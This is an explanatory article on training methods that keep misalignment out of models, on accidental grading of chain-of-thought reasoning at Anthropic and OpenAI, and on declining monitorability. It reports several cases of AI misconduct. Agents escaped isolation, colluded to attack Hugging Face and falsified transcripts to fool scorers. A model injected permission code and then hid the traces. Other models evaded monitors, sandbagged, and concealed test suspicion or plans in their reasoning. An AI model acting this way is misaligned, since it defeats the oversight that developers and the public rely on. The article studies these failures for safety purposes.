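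Sometimes the shortcut disappears without any intervention. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-weight model on insecure code with LoRA, which saves compute by training only small additions to the weights, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they updated all the weights on the same data, only 0.3% were. They suggest that a model learns the narrow skill directly if training can change enough of it. But updating all the weights doesn't always prevent misalignment, since a model trained this way on bad medical advice still gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

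### Adding a trait so that the model does not learn it

Preventative steering, which Anthropic compared to a vaccine, adds the direction of the unwanted trait only during training. In the pirate calculation, this means adding 1 to a + b from outside. The total is then already 1, so training has no gap to close and leaves a and b at zero. When the developer removes the added 1, the total falls to zero and the model speaks normally.

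If the developer instead subtracts 1 during training to push the model away from the trait, the model can match the text only if a + b reaches 2. The same calculation therefore predicts that when the subtraction ends, the model will talk like a pirate twice as strongly as the text did.

Drake and Eberstadt observed this effect. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned persona. The share of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% without steering to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. Steering along random directions of the same strength gave between 15.5% and 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona. The result supports the explanation behind preventative steering, although the experiment did the reverse of that method. It is also a warning to developers, because steering a model away from a bad trait during training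 sounds safer.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that acting against a persona direction does not work in every case. It should work where the persona is a shortcut to some other skill, but may backfire where the persona is part of what the training teaches. Nadaf's projection, however, prevented misalignment from training on harmful advice, where the persona is arguably part of what is taught. He notes that projection and subtraction are different operations. The model can compensate for subtraction by adding more along the direction, whereas projection removes anything it adds there.

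If preventative steering works as the calculation suggests, it should do little harm to probes. Training would not push the model to learn the trait or to represent it along a different direction, so a direction that represented the trait before training should still represent it afterwards. The misalignment rates above don't test this prediction. Researchers could test it directly by fitting a new probe to the trained model and comparing it with the old one on examples of the trait.

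Inoculation prompting, a related method, applies the same principle without reading the model's internals. The developer adds a sentence to each training example that makes the bad behaviour expected, for instance by asking for insecure code. This makes the example weaker evidence of bad character. In Drake and Eberstadt's test, the method reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0.0%. Since the developer uses no interpretability measure in training, every measure remains available as an independent check. But Nadaf warns that suppressed misalignment can return when a prompt encourages it, so a low average rate does not prove that training has removed it.

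### Choosing where the model learns something

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted concept but confines the learning to a chosen part of the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by a mask m that depends on the training example. For an activation a, the network passes on

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to a, so the network computes the same answer as before. In the backward pass, the gradient through a is multiplied by m. If m is 1, the example trains the weights behind that activation as usual, and if m is 0, it leaves them alone. A developer could send the gradients from pirate speech to one block of neurons and delete that block after training. The text gets the pirate voice it calls for, so nothing pushes the model to learn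 it elsewhere.

The clearest test of whether this works used images of handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress each image into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate decoder on each half, without letting the decoders influence the network. The decoder for the second half rebuilt 5 to 9 well, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. These decoders served as a held-out measure and confirmed that most of the information about each digit was in the intended half.

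In language models, the effect spread beyond the routed words. After the researchers routed the word "California" to a single number in a model's activations, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that number too. The researchers call this absorption. Once a region of the network has learned something useful for a related example, that region helps predict the example too, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. The developer therefore does not need to label every case.

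A larger experiment tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights. The researchers routed 20 words, including "virus" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons in the first eight layers, and deleted the neurons after training. The deletion initially damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on biology texts related to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. The researchers repaired the general damage with a short period of further training, then trained the model on two of the biology texts to see how easily the knowledge returned. Afterward, the loss remained 0.182 above its original level on the biology texts and 0.032 above it on ordinary text, a modest gap that appeared only after the repair. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation lowered the biology figure only to 0.171, so the model had lost more than its knowledge of those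 words.

The experiment closest to the problem of a model that evades its monitor used a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid. The researchers wanted the agent to reach a diamond rather than a ghost, but they could tell the two apart only on some squares, and the agent could see which ones. Under ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts on those squares and to go to nearby ghosts on the others.

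Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to train an agent with two modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. When an episode was observed, the observation determined which module learned from it. Unobserved episodes trained the whole network. After training, they used only the diamond module, and the agent headed for diamonds even on unobserved squares. With 5% of squares under observation, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation. The observations did not change the reward, so the agent gained nothing by behaving differently when observed.

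The method's results depend heavily on which data the developer routes, how large the region is and how strong the masks are. In a test on children's stories, routing more data made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep. The agent still worked after the researchers switched off the ghost module, but Cloud and colleagues do not expect this to happen in general.

In these experiments, the labels came from visible words and outcomes, so the researchers did not use up an interpretability measure to get them. Routing could even provide a new measure, since a developer who knows which region of the network holds a capability can monitor that region's activity. If the developer used a probe to select the data instead, any examples it missed would train the whole network, and the developer would have to rely on absorption to keep what the network learned from them inside the region.

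## Chain of thought that was graded by accident

Goodfire and the other researchers who trained with model internals did so on purpose, and could plan their checks in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI both meant to keep written reasoning out of training, but each disclosed in 2026 that they had accidentally exposed it to the reward.

Developers can easily grade a model's chain of thought by accident. For reinforcement learning, they build many environments, each of which combines a task with code that computes the reward. The model's response contains its reasoning, followed by an answer or a series of actions, and the reward code should receive the response without the reasoning. If someone forgets to remove the reasoning in one environment, the mistake may go unnoticed because the model still collects rewards and improves. But its reasoning can now affect the score.

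### Anthropic's reward code

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assesses the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic says it does not train against monitors that read written reasoning or activations, with two exceptions. One is a technical error that allowed reward code to read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

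The other exception came at an earlier stage, when Anthropic trained the model to imitate transcripts from previous models. Some of these transcripts had passed through filters that had access to the reasoning. Filtering influences a model less than a reward does, but it still favours reasoning that passes the filter.

The 8% figure is the share of episodes exposed, and the pressure on the reasoning could be much smaller. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total will probably give the same reward whatever reasoning the model wrote. A preference model, which predicts what people would like, may well give a lower score to reasoning that is rude or admits to cheating. Anthropic says preference models received the reasoning in some cases, but doesn't say how many.

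Anthropic reports that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. Its account of the 8% error is partly redacted and does not explain how anyone noticed it or what engineers changed afterwards. The company does not believe such errors create significant safety risks at this level of capability, but says they "reflect a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

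Anthropic also says it does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning. One relevant test is SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time when they wrote long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic considers this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes. On a second test of the same kind, which the company thinks better represents its internal use, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or slightly below its predecessor, depending on the setting. It was also worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret over long conversations.

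None of these comparisons isolates the error. Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error, so it can't serve as an unexposed model, and Mythos Preview is also much more capable. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's criticism of Anthropic points to a better comparison. Since the error affected only three areas, researchers could test whether the model controls its reasoning differently in those areas than in software engineering. A clear difference would suggest that the exposure had an effect. No difference would be harder to interpret, because the model uses the same weights in every area, so a habit learned in one may carry over to the others.

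Anthropic found that Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its written reasoning. This is good evidence that the model was not hiding useful information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. But the test can't detect a thought that the model never wrote down, and a grader that penalized certain thoughts would train the model to leave them out.

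### A check that takes a few hours

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, mainly criticises how Anthropic develops its models. It lists two earlier exposures. Anthropic's oversight process had access to Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because the company had unclear priorities about whether to avoid this. A separate technical error then exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding that error. Instead, the larger error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models.

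Redwood suggests a simple audit, in which someone takes 100 random episodes and reads exactly what the reward code received. If a share s of all episodes is exposed, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^100

The table shows this formula's results for the two Anthropic errors and for the 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts that an OpenAI grader scored with access to the model's reasoning.

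| Error | Share exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | under 1% |

An audit of this size would almost certainly have caught the 8% error if the auditor knew that exposed reasoning was a fault, but it would probably have missed the earlier error. Redwood adds that developers may not have a representative sample until they have trained a first model, but that they could still have found the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in time to protect Mythos Preview.

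To catch rare errors, Redwood proposes an automatic test. The developer takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning and recomputes the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader must be reacting to the reasoning. The test can cover far more episodes than a person could read, and it flags reward code only when the reasoning affects the reward, not when the code receives the reasoning but doesn't use it.

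Redwood, an outsider, estimates that noticing the error should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a somewhat reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Even if the work took ten times as long, it would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Redwood guesses that the error happened because many groups built environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all, though it says it is speculating wildly about the cause.

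Redwood Research qualifies its criticism by acknowledging that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning for the conclusions of its risk report, so protecting the chain of thought was not a top priority. Redwood also doesn't treat these incidents as typical of the company's safety work. Its larger worry is that developers will hand more of the work to AI systems while people have less time to check it. A similar mistake could then expose the test scenarios or audits that developers rely on to decide whether to release a model.

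In the same article, Redwood congratulated OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI disclosed its own error in May 2026.

### OpenAI's graders

OpenAI used language models as graders to read transcripts of a model's attempts and produce scores that contributed to the reward. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some of these graders were mistakenly given access to the chain of thought during the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

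OpenAI found the problem by scanning past runs with a system it had built to automatically detect training on chains of thought. Redwood hopes the system will also prevent a repeat. OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft of its findings and added information when Redwood's reviewer said important facts were missing.

To find out whether the models had become harder to monitor, OpenAI first checked how much the reasoning had influenced the scores. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders without access that were given slightly different instructions, so any influence was too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the instructions.

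OpenAI then ran the trained models through its standard set of monitorability tests, which it introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

In a third group of experiments, OpenAI deliberately let graders influence chains of thought to see how much pressure would change them. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to graders than the training of any affected released model had, and various properties of the reasoning did not change. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. This does not rule out a small effect or a change in something the tests did not measure.

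### Redwood's assessment

Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have added about deploying the models. The evidence ruled out a large, easily measured effect, which had been plausible beforehand.

The remaining concern is rare statements. The reviewer imagines a model that mentions a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scores. The grader marks down those attempts and scores the rest normally. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning the goal, but its reasoning is otherwise unchanged, so its monitorability score stays the same.

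In this scenario the grader would penalise 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts, or 15 in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which would be right if the 0.1% were 1%.) Neither of OpenAI's first two tests would be likely to detect such a rare event. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario was unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

A grader could also react weakly to the reasoning in many attempts. The reviewer supposes that graders without access might disagree 3% of the time because of small differences in their instructions. If so, OpenAI's comparison could not exclude a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. In the policy-gradient formula, a component of the reward that is a hundred times smaller pushes the weights a hundred times less, so the reviewer multiplies the share of attempts by the strength of the influence:

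1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion tokens = 1.5 billion tokens

Here 10 trillion tokens is the reviewer's guess at the size of the whole training run. The result is a rough upper limit on the amount of training, measured as if the reasoning alone had determined the reward. It could exceed the total reinforcement learning in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI knows the real size of its run but treats it as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't improve on the guess.

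OpenAI's third group of experiments partly answers this, because it tested large amounts of pressure directly. The reviewer found it compelling for the properties that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model's willingness to mention a bad motive may change much faster than a confident tone. A sentence that mentions one rarely appears and doesn't help solve the task, so the model can drop it with almost no loss in performance. The reviewer would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties of this kind.

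The reviewer estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the training suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similar statements. Even if it did, the model would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning while carrying it out, because planning the action takes thought. A monitor for attacks would still work, but researchers looking for early signs of bad motives would lose evidence. Later models trained on this model's output could inherit the problem.

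The reviewer's judgment depends on trusting OpenAI. It looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes the unpublished details support the company, and somewhat weaker to one who ignores claims without published evidence. The reviewer says it would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### Answers and reasoning share their weights

Keeping reasoning away from graders does not fully protect it, because training on answers can also change how a model reasons. Write z for the reasoning and y for the answer. The probability of the whole response is π(z) · π(y | z), so the policy-gradient update becomes

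change in θ ∝ average of (R − c) · [∇ log π(z) + ∇ log π(y | z)]

where R now depends only on the answer. The first term in the square brackets makes reasoning more likely if a highly rewarded answer followed it, even though no grader read the reasoning.

Suppose a coding model sometimes cheats by editing the tests, and a grader gives each answer 1 point, or 0 if the answer admits the cheating. The answer admits it 60% of the time when the model planned the edit openly in its reasoning, but only 10% of the time when the reasoning doesn't mention the edit. Open reasoning therefore earns 0.4 points on average, and silent reasoning earns 0.9. If the two are equally common, the overall average is 0.65. Open reasoning scores 0.25 below that average and silent reasoning 0.25 above it, so training makes open reasoning less common and silent reasoning more common. The numbers are invented, but they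 illustrate how a grader that never receives the reasoning can still teach a model to hide its plans there.

The developer could delete the first term, but that would also remove the main way the model learns to reason better. The second term would still change the reasoning, because it adjusts weights that produce both the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns never to write "I edited the tests" in an answer may also become less likely to write it in its reasoning.

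This spillover should be stronger if a model does not clearly separate thinking from answering. Anthropic reports that the responses users read from Mythos Preview occasionally include text that resembles its private reasoning. Training then makes that text more user-friendly, and the company says this may carry over to the private reasoning and make the model less likely to reveal secrets there.

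Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's training in effect optimises against it. He suspects spillover from answers, as well as example transcripts in which a model has clearly done some reasoning without writing it out. He does not think the accidental exposures were the main cause. His view is informed, but he offers no measurement that separates these causes.

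Example transcripts can also pass on the effects of old training decisions. Anthropic starts a new model's training with reasoning from earlier models, which learned from still earlier ones. The first models in this chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI also trains some models on the output of previous ones. A commenter on Redwood's review adds that even faultless transcripts might teach a model that its reasoning should look presentable.

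The reviewer thinks it is very plausible that spillover and inheritance matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading. Developers can fix reward code quickly once they find the error, but a habit that has passed through several generations of models may be much harder to remove. Rules that keep graders from reading the reasoning are therefore useful but insufficient.

### Control over the reasoning

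A chain of thought can also become less informative without any pressure from graders, for example if a model deliberately changes how it reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) examines whether models can do this, an ability the company calls controllability. A model with little control over its reasoning would struggle to disguise a plan from a monitor.

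The researchers made more than 13,000 tasks by combining problems from existing benchmarks with instructions on how to write the reasoning. A model might have to use only lowercase letters, add a given word to every sentence, or reason about a genetics question without writing "chromosome". The score was the share of chains of thought that followed the instruction. Across 13 models, no current frontier model scored above 15.4%, and the lowest score was 0.1%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that OpenAI may not have counted as current.

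The models were much better at controlling their final answers, with scores between 37.8% and 69.3%, so they could generally follow such instructions. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it noted that it had already used the word and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models whose reasoning had reached a grader, controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The accidental grading evidently hadn't given it much deliberate control. But following an instruction about vocabulary is different from habitually leaving out a bad motive, so this doesn't settle Redwood's question. When OpenAI published these results, it restated its commitment not to optimise its frontier models' reasoning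 directly, and two months later it disclosed that it had done so by accident.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. The scores have since risen sharply. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, followed 60.9% of such instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol had followed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. All three scores are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. They are not directly comparable with the score for GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose chains of thought were probably longer, because longer reasoning is harder for models to control.

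Astra also wrote substantially less reasoning in some tests when it knew that someone was monitoring it. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote only commands and no reasoning. It became even harder to monitor when OpenAI explicitly told it to evade monitoring. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI later found GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

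### Reasoning that models no longer need to write

In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a broader investigation into why monitorability declines. The paper examines pretraining (the initial training on very large amounts of text), architecture, reinforcement learning and data written by other models. The researchers measured controllability again, and also measured how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning.

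The two quantities correspond to different ways a monitor can fail. A model that controls its written reasoning can write something misleading or leave out the important part. A model that doesn't need written reasoning may do the relevant work in its activations, where a monitor reading the text won't see it. As models get better at reasoning silently, fewer tasks force them to reason in writing, and Korbak and colleagues had based much of their hope for monitoring on that need. Greenblatt thinks that training against the chain of thought mostly makes models less inclined to write down what they could have done silently anyway, and does little to improve silent reasoning. If that is right, the improvement that OpenAI found needs another explanation.

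OpenAI traces it to better pretraining and to some changes in architecture. Researchers often measure pretraining by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. Lower perplexity means better predictions. To predict well, a model has to do more of the relevant computation before it writes the next token, and this ability also helps it solve problems without writing out its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence that base models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning after fine-tuning.

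This is a correlation across models, and better models usually differ from earlier ones in many ways. The mechanism is plausible, though, and would be very hard to avoid, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower the loss. Developers have more choice about architecture. draganover points to reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers several times. This allows more reasoning steps per token, none of which appear in the text.

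Cost may also encourage developers to make models reason less in writing. According to Inc. Russia's account of earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain, and the small model is easier to monitor. But the small model uses more computation, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

OpenAI describes both quantities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects that models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Inc. Russia adds that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring, so a high controllability score is not evidence that a model is deceiving anyone.

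### Why the findings on reinforcement learning differ

OpenAI's two studies had conflicting results on reinforcement learning. In March, the researchers found that it reduced controllability. For example, the controllability score of a version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can data written by other models. Both studies measured controllability, so a difference between proxies does not explain the conflict.

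The kind of training may explain it. In the OLMo run, the model was rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems, which did nothing to maintain its ability to follow instructions about style. Training that shifted the reasoning towards whatever solved the problem could easily weaken that ability. A commercial model is also trained to follow detailed instructions, use tools and work on long tasks. If this makes it better at following instructions in general, the improvement may extend to instructions about its reasoning, for the same reason that other changes to its answers spill over into its reasoning.

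Model size could also matter. In March, OpenAI found that larger open models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, although the effect levelled off. According to Inc. Russia, the November study covered OpenAI's own models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. These are far more capable than a model with 7 billion weights, so results from one model of that size may not apply to them.

These explanations are inferences from the two set-ups. Researchers could test them by training one model on mathematics alone and an identical copy on mathematics mixed with instruction-following, then repeating the comparison with larger models. Until someone does, the OLMo result is weak evidence that more reinforcement learning will keep a frontier model's reasoning hard to control. The November finding is more relevant to such models, but it shows only that reinforcement learning can raise controllability.

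## What developers lose when a measure stops informing them

When a monitor raises no alarm, the developer has some reason to think the model is safe. The strength of that reason depends on how often the monitor would flag an unsafe model. A model's written reasoning can become less informative if developers accidentally grade it or change the pretraining or architecture. In either case, the monitor raises fewer alarms, which makes the model look safer.

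Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and believes from past tests that its monitor clears 95% of sound models but only 10% of faulty ones. After a clean result, the developer lowers its estimate of the risk to about 1.2%. But if the monitor now clears sound and faulty models equally often, the risk is still 10%. A developer that releases any model with an estimated risk below 2% would release this one, at more than eight times the risk it estimated. Without a monitor, it would have held the model back or looked for other evidence.

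The numbers are invented, but Redwood Research warns of the same false confidence in its criticism of Anthropic. It compares measurements of capability and alignment to a map that developers plan to use during rapid AI progress, possibly for decisions such as when to pause.

### Suspicion of a test that the model did not write down

Anthropic examined both the written reasoning and the activations of Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, interpretability tools found signs that the model suspected it was being tested, though its written reasoning didn't mention this. A developer who read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

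A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Let r be the rate at which it misbehaves when it suspects nothing, and assume that it never misbehaves when it does suspect a test. If the 29% of tests it suspects are spread evenly across the test set, the developer observes a rate of 0.71r, so an observed 1% means a true rate of about 1.4%, which is a modest correction. But the tests that tempt a model most may also look the most artificial. If the 29% included every test with a serious temptation, the developer could observe no misbehaviour and still not know how the model would respond to a real temptation.

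A developer therefore can't judge from the percentage alone how far to discount the results. The developer can learn more by suppressing the model's internal representation of suspicion and repeating the tests. If behaviour gets worse, some of the good behaviour probably depended on the suspicion. Anthropic devotes a section of the model's system card to inhibiting these representations.

Internal readings can also be wrong, and training on this one could have lowered the 29% without removing the suspicion. Later models also had suspicions they didn't write out. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates of test awareness and of reasoning about being graded as significant, and says that these were "not always verbalized".

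Transformer describes another case in which examining a model's activations changed the explanation of what it had done. An early version of Mythos Preview injected code into a file to give itself permission for an edit it was not allowed to make. It then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. Internal representations of concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and an interpreter model described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic called such cover-ups extremely rare, and the final version seems to behave better.

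Without the internal reading, a developer might have treated the incident as clumsiness and repaired the permissions system. Redwood Research suggests more generally that misleading reasoning may lead developers who notice bad behaviour to wrongly conclude that it was unintentional.

### Fewer alarms from a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports two findings that are hard to interpret together. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was harder to monitor and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

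The number of correct flags depends on both the model and the monitor:

correct flags = instances of misbehaviour × share that the monitor catches

Suppose a model called Sol misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 80% of these cases, giving 80 flags. A second model, Astra, gets only 40 flags. Astra may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80%, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40%. Developers can't tell from the flags alone whether Astra behaves better or the monitor has become less effective.

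Astra probably did improve. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, it was less likely to violate safety and security restrictions, and a monitor can recognise many harmful actions from the commands alone. But OpenAI does not say in the overview how much the flags depended on reading Astra's reasoning, so the halving is a poor estimate of the size of the improvement.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes went undetected during sabotage tasks. Hidden underperformance is a particular problem for release decisions because developers choose safeguards based on what a model can do. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, the number of such tasks grows as models learn to do more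 without writing out their reasoning.

In the overview, OpenAI gives no cause for the decline, so Astra is not evidence that training on written reasoning caused it. The company released the model and extended misalignment monitoring to all external use with tools. Wider monitoring will catch more misbehaviour that leaves a visible trace, but it will do little to detect plans that the model no longer writes down. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought.

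### Arguments for continuing a training run

OpenAI said on 16 September 2026 that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Twelve days later, OpenAI published guidelines for the evidence a developer should gather during training.

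The guidelines borrow the idea of a safety case from other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the idea before deployment, calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

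The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts of OpenAI's plan. Alignment training is meant to make the model less inclined to misbehave, and containment is meant to limit what it can reach. Monitoring is meant to detect misaligned actions as they happen, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before it does harm. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders.

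OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company relies more heavily on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. It adds that the company should not rely on containment alone, so monitoring has to support much of the argument.

Monitoring also gives developers evidence about the other two pillars, alignment and containment. Developers judge alignment partly by how often the monitor reports misbehaviour, and they may learn of a containment failure the same way. If the monitor stops working without anyone noticing, they may take the lack of reports as evidence that all three pillars are working.

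As a safeguard, OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that would block further progress. If a developer measures recognition from the written reasoning, a model that suspects a test but doesn't say so in its reasoning will pass. If the developer reads activations instead, but adjusts the model after every failure until it passes, the threshold puts pressure on training.

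### Explaining the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into this way. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

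METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how readable reasoning helped afterwards. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought.

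METR found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked, because they hoped to get passing scores on impossible tasks. An investigator who saw only the break-in might have concluded that they wanted to steal the answers. The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI therefore probably could not have prevented the attack just by stating the limits more clearly. The agents' messages also contained much of the evidence about who coordinated the work, but their reasoning was especially useful for finding out what each agent knew and why it took part.

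The records of the agents' actions were not fully reliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately misrepresented, although METR found only small, obvious tests of this. One transcript contained a false output, and the agent noted in its reasoning that the falsification had worked. When agents gave a reason for wanting to alter their transcripts, it was always to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

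The agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have read that too. METR is unsure why, but suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. The agents could also have drawn on the published description of ExploitGym or on general knowledge of how scorers work. If the first explanation is right, OpenAI's effort to avoid training on the reasoning preserved evidence that investigators could use when the record of actions became doubtful.

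The reasoning was still imperfect evidence, since the motive an agent writes down may not be its real one. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, to read much of them. METR found that this model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the resulting account may be too charitable to the agents.

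METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. In its broader proposal for such investigations, reported by The Decoder, it says investigators should ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The model's reasoning at successive checkpoints could help answer both questions. If that reasoning became less informative partway through training, investigators could conclude that the model had lost a motive when it had only stopped mentioning it.

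Readable reasoning may also help a developer stop an attack. OpenAI replayed the incident through its expanded monitoring, which covers both activations and reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alarm came more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The agents in the replay had discussed their plans openly, and agents that wrote less might have triggered the alarm later or not at all.

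### Concealment in the next model's training data

Redwood Research warns that a new model can inherit misleading reasoning from an older model's transcripts. Filtering the transcripts can make this worse.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts and the model cheats in 100 of them. It mentions the cheating in its reasoning in 60 of these, but not in the other 40. A monitor that reads the reasoning removes the 60 open cases. The share of transcripts with cheating falls from 10% to about 4%, which is a benefit. But none of the remaining examples of cheating mention it in the reasoning, so a model that learns to cheat from this data also learns to leave the cheating out of its reasoning.

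The developer may not notice, because the new model's reasoning looks clean from the start. Comparing the new model with the older one can reveal a change, but not a habit that both share. To find the concealed cases, the developer needs evidence from outside the reasoning, such as a log of the files the model opened.

Outsiders also have difficulty tracing where a model's training data came from. OpenAI told METR that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model not intended for production. METR's investigation did not cover whether that model might eventually have contributed to production models, for example by generating training data.

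### How much do developers rely on these measures?

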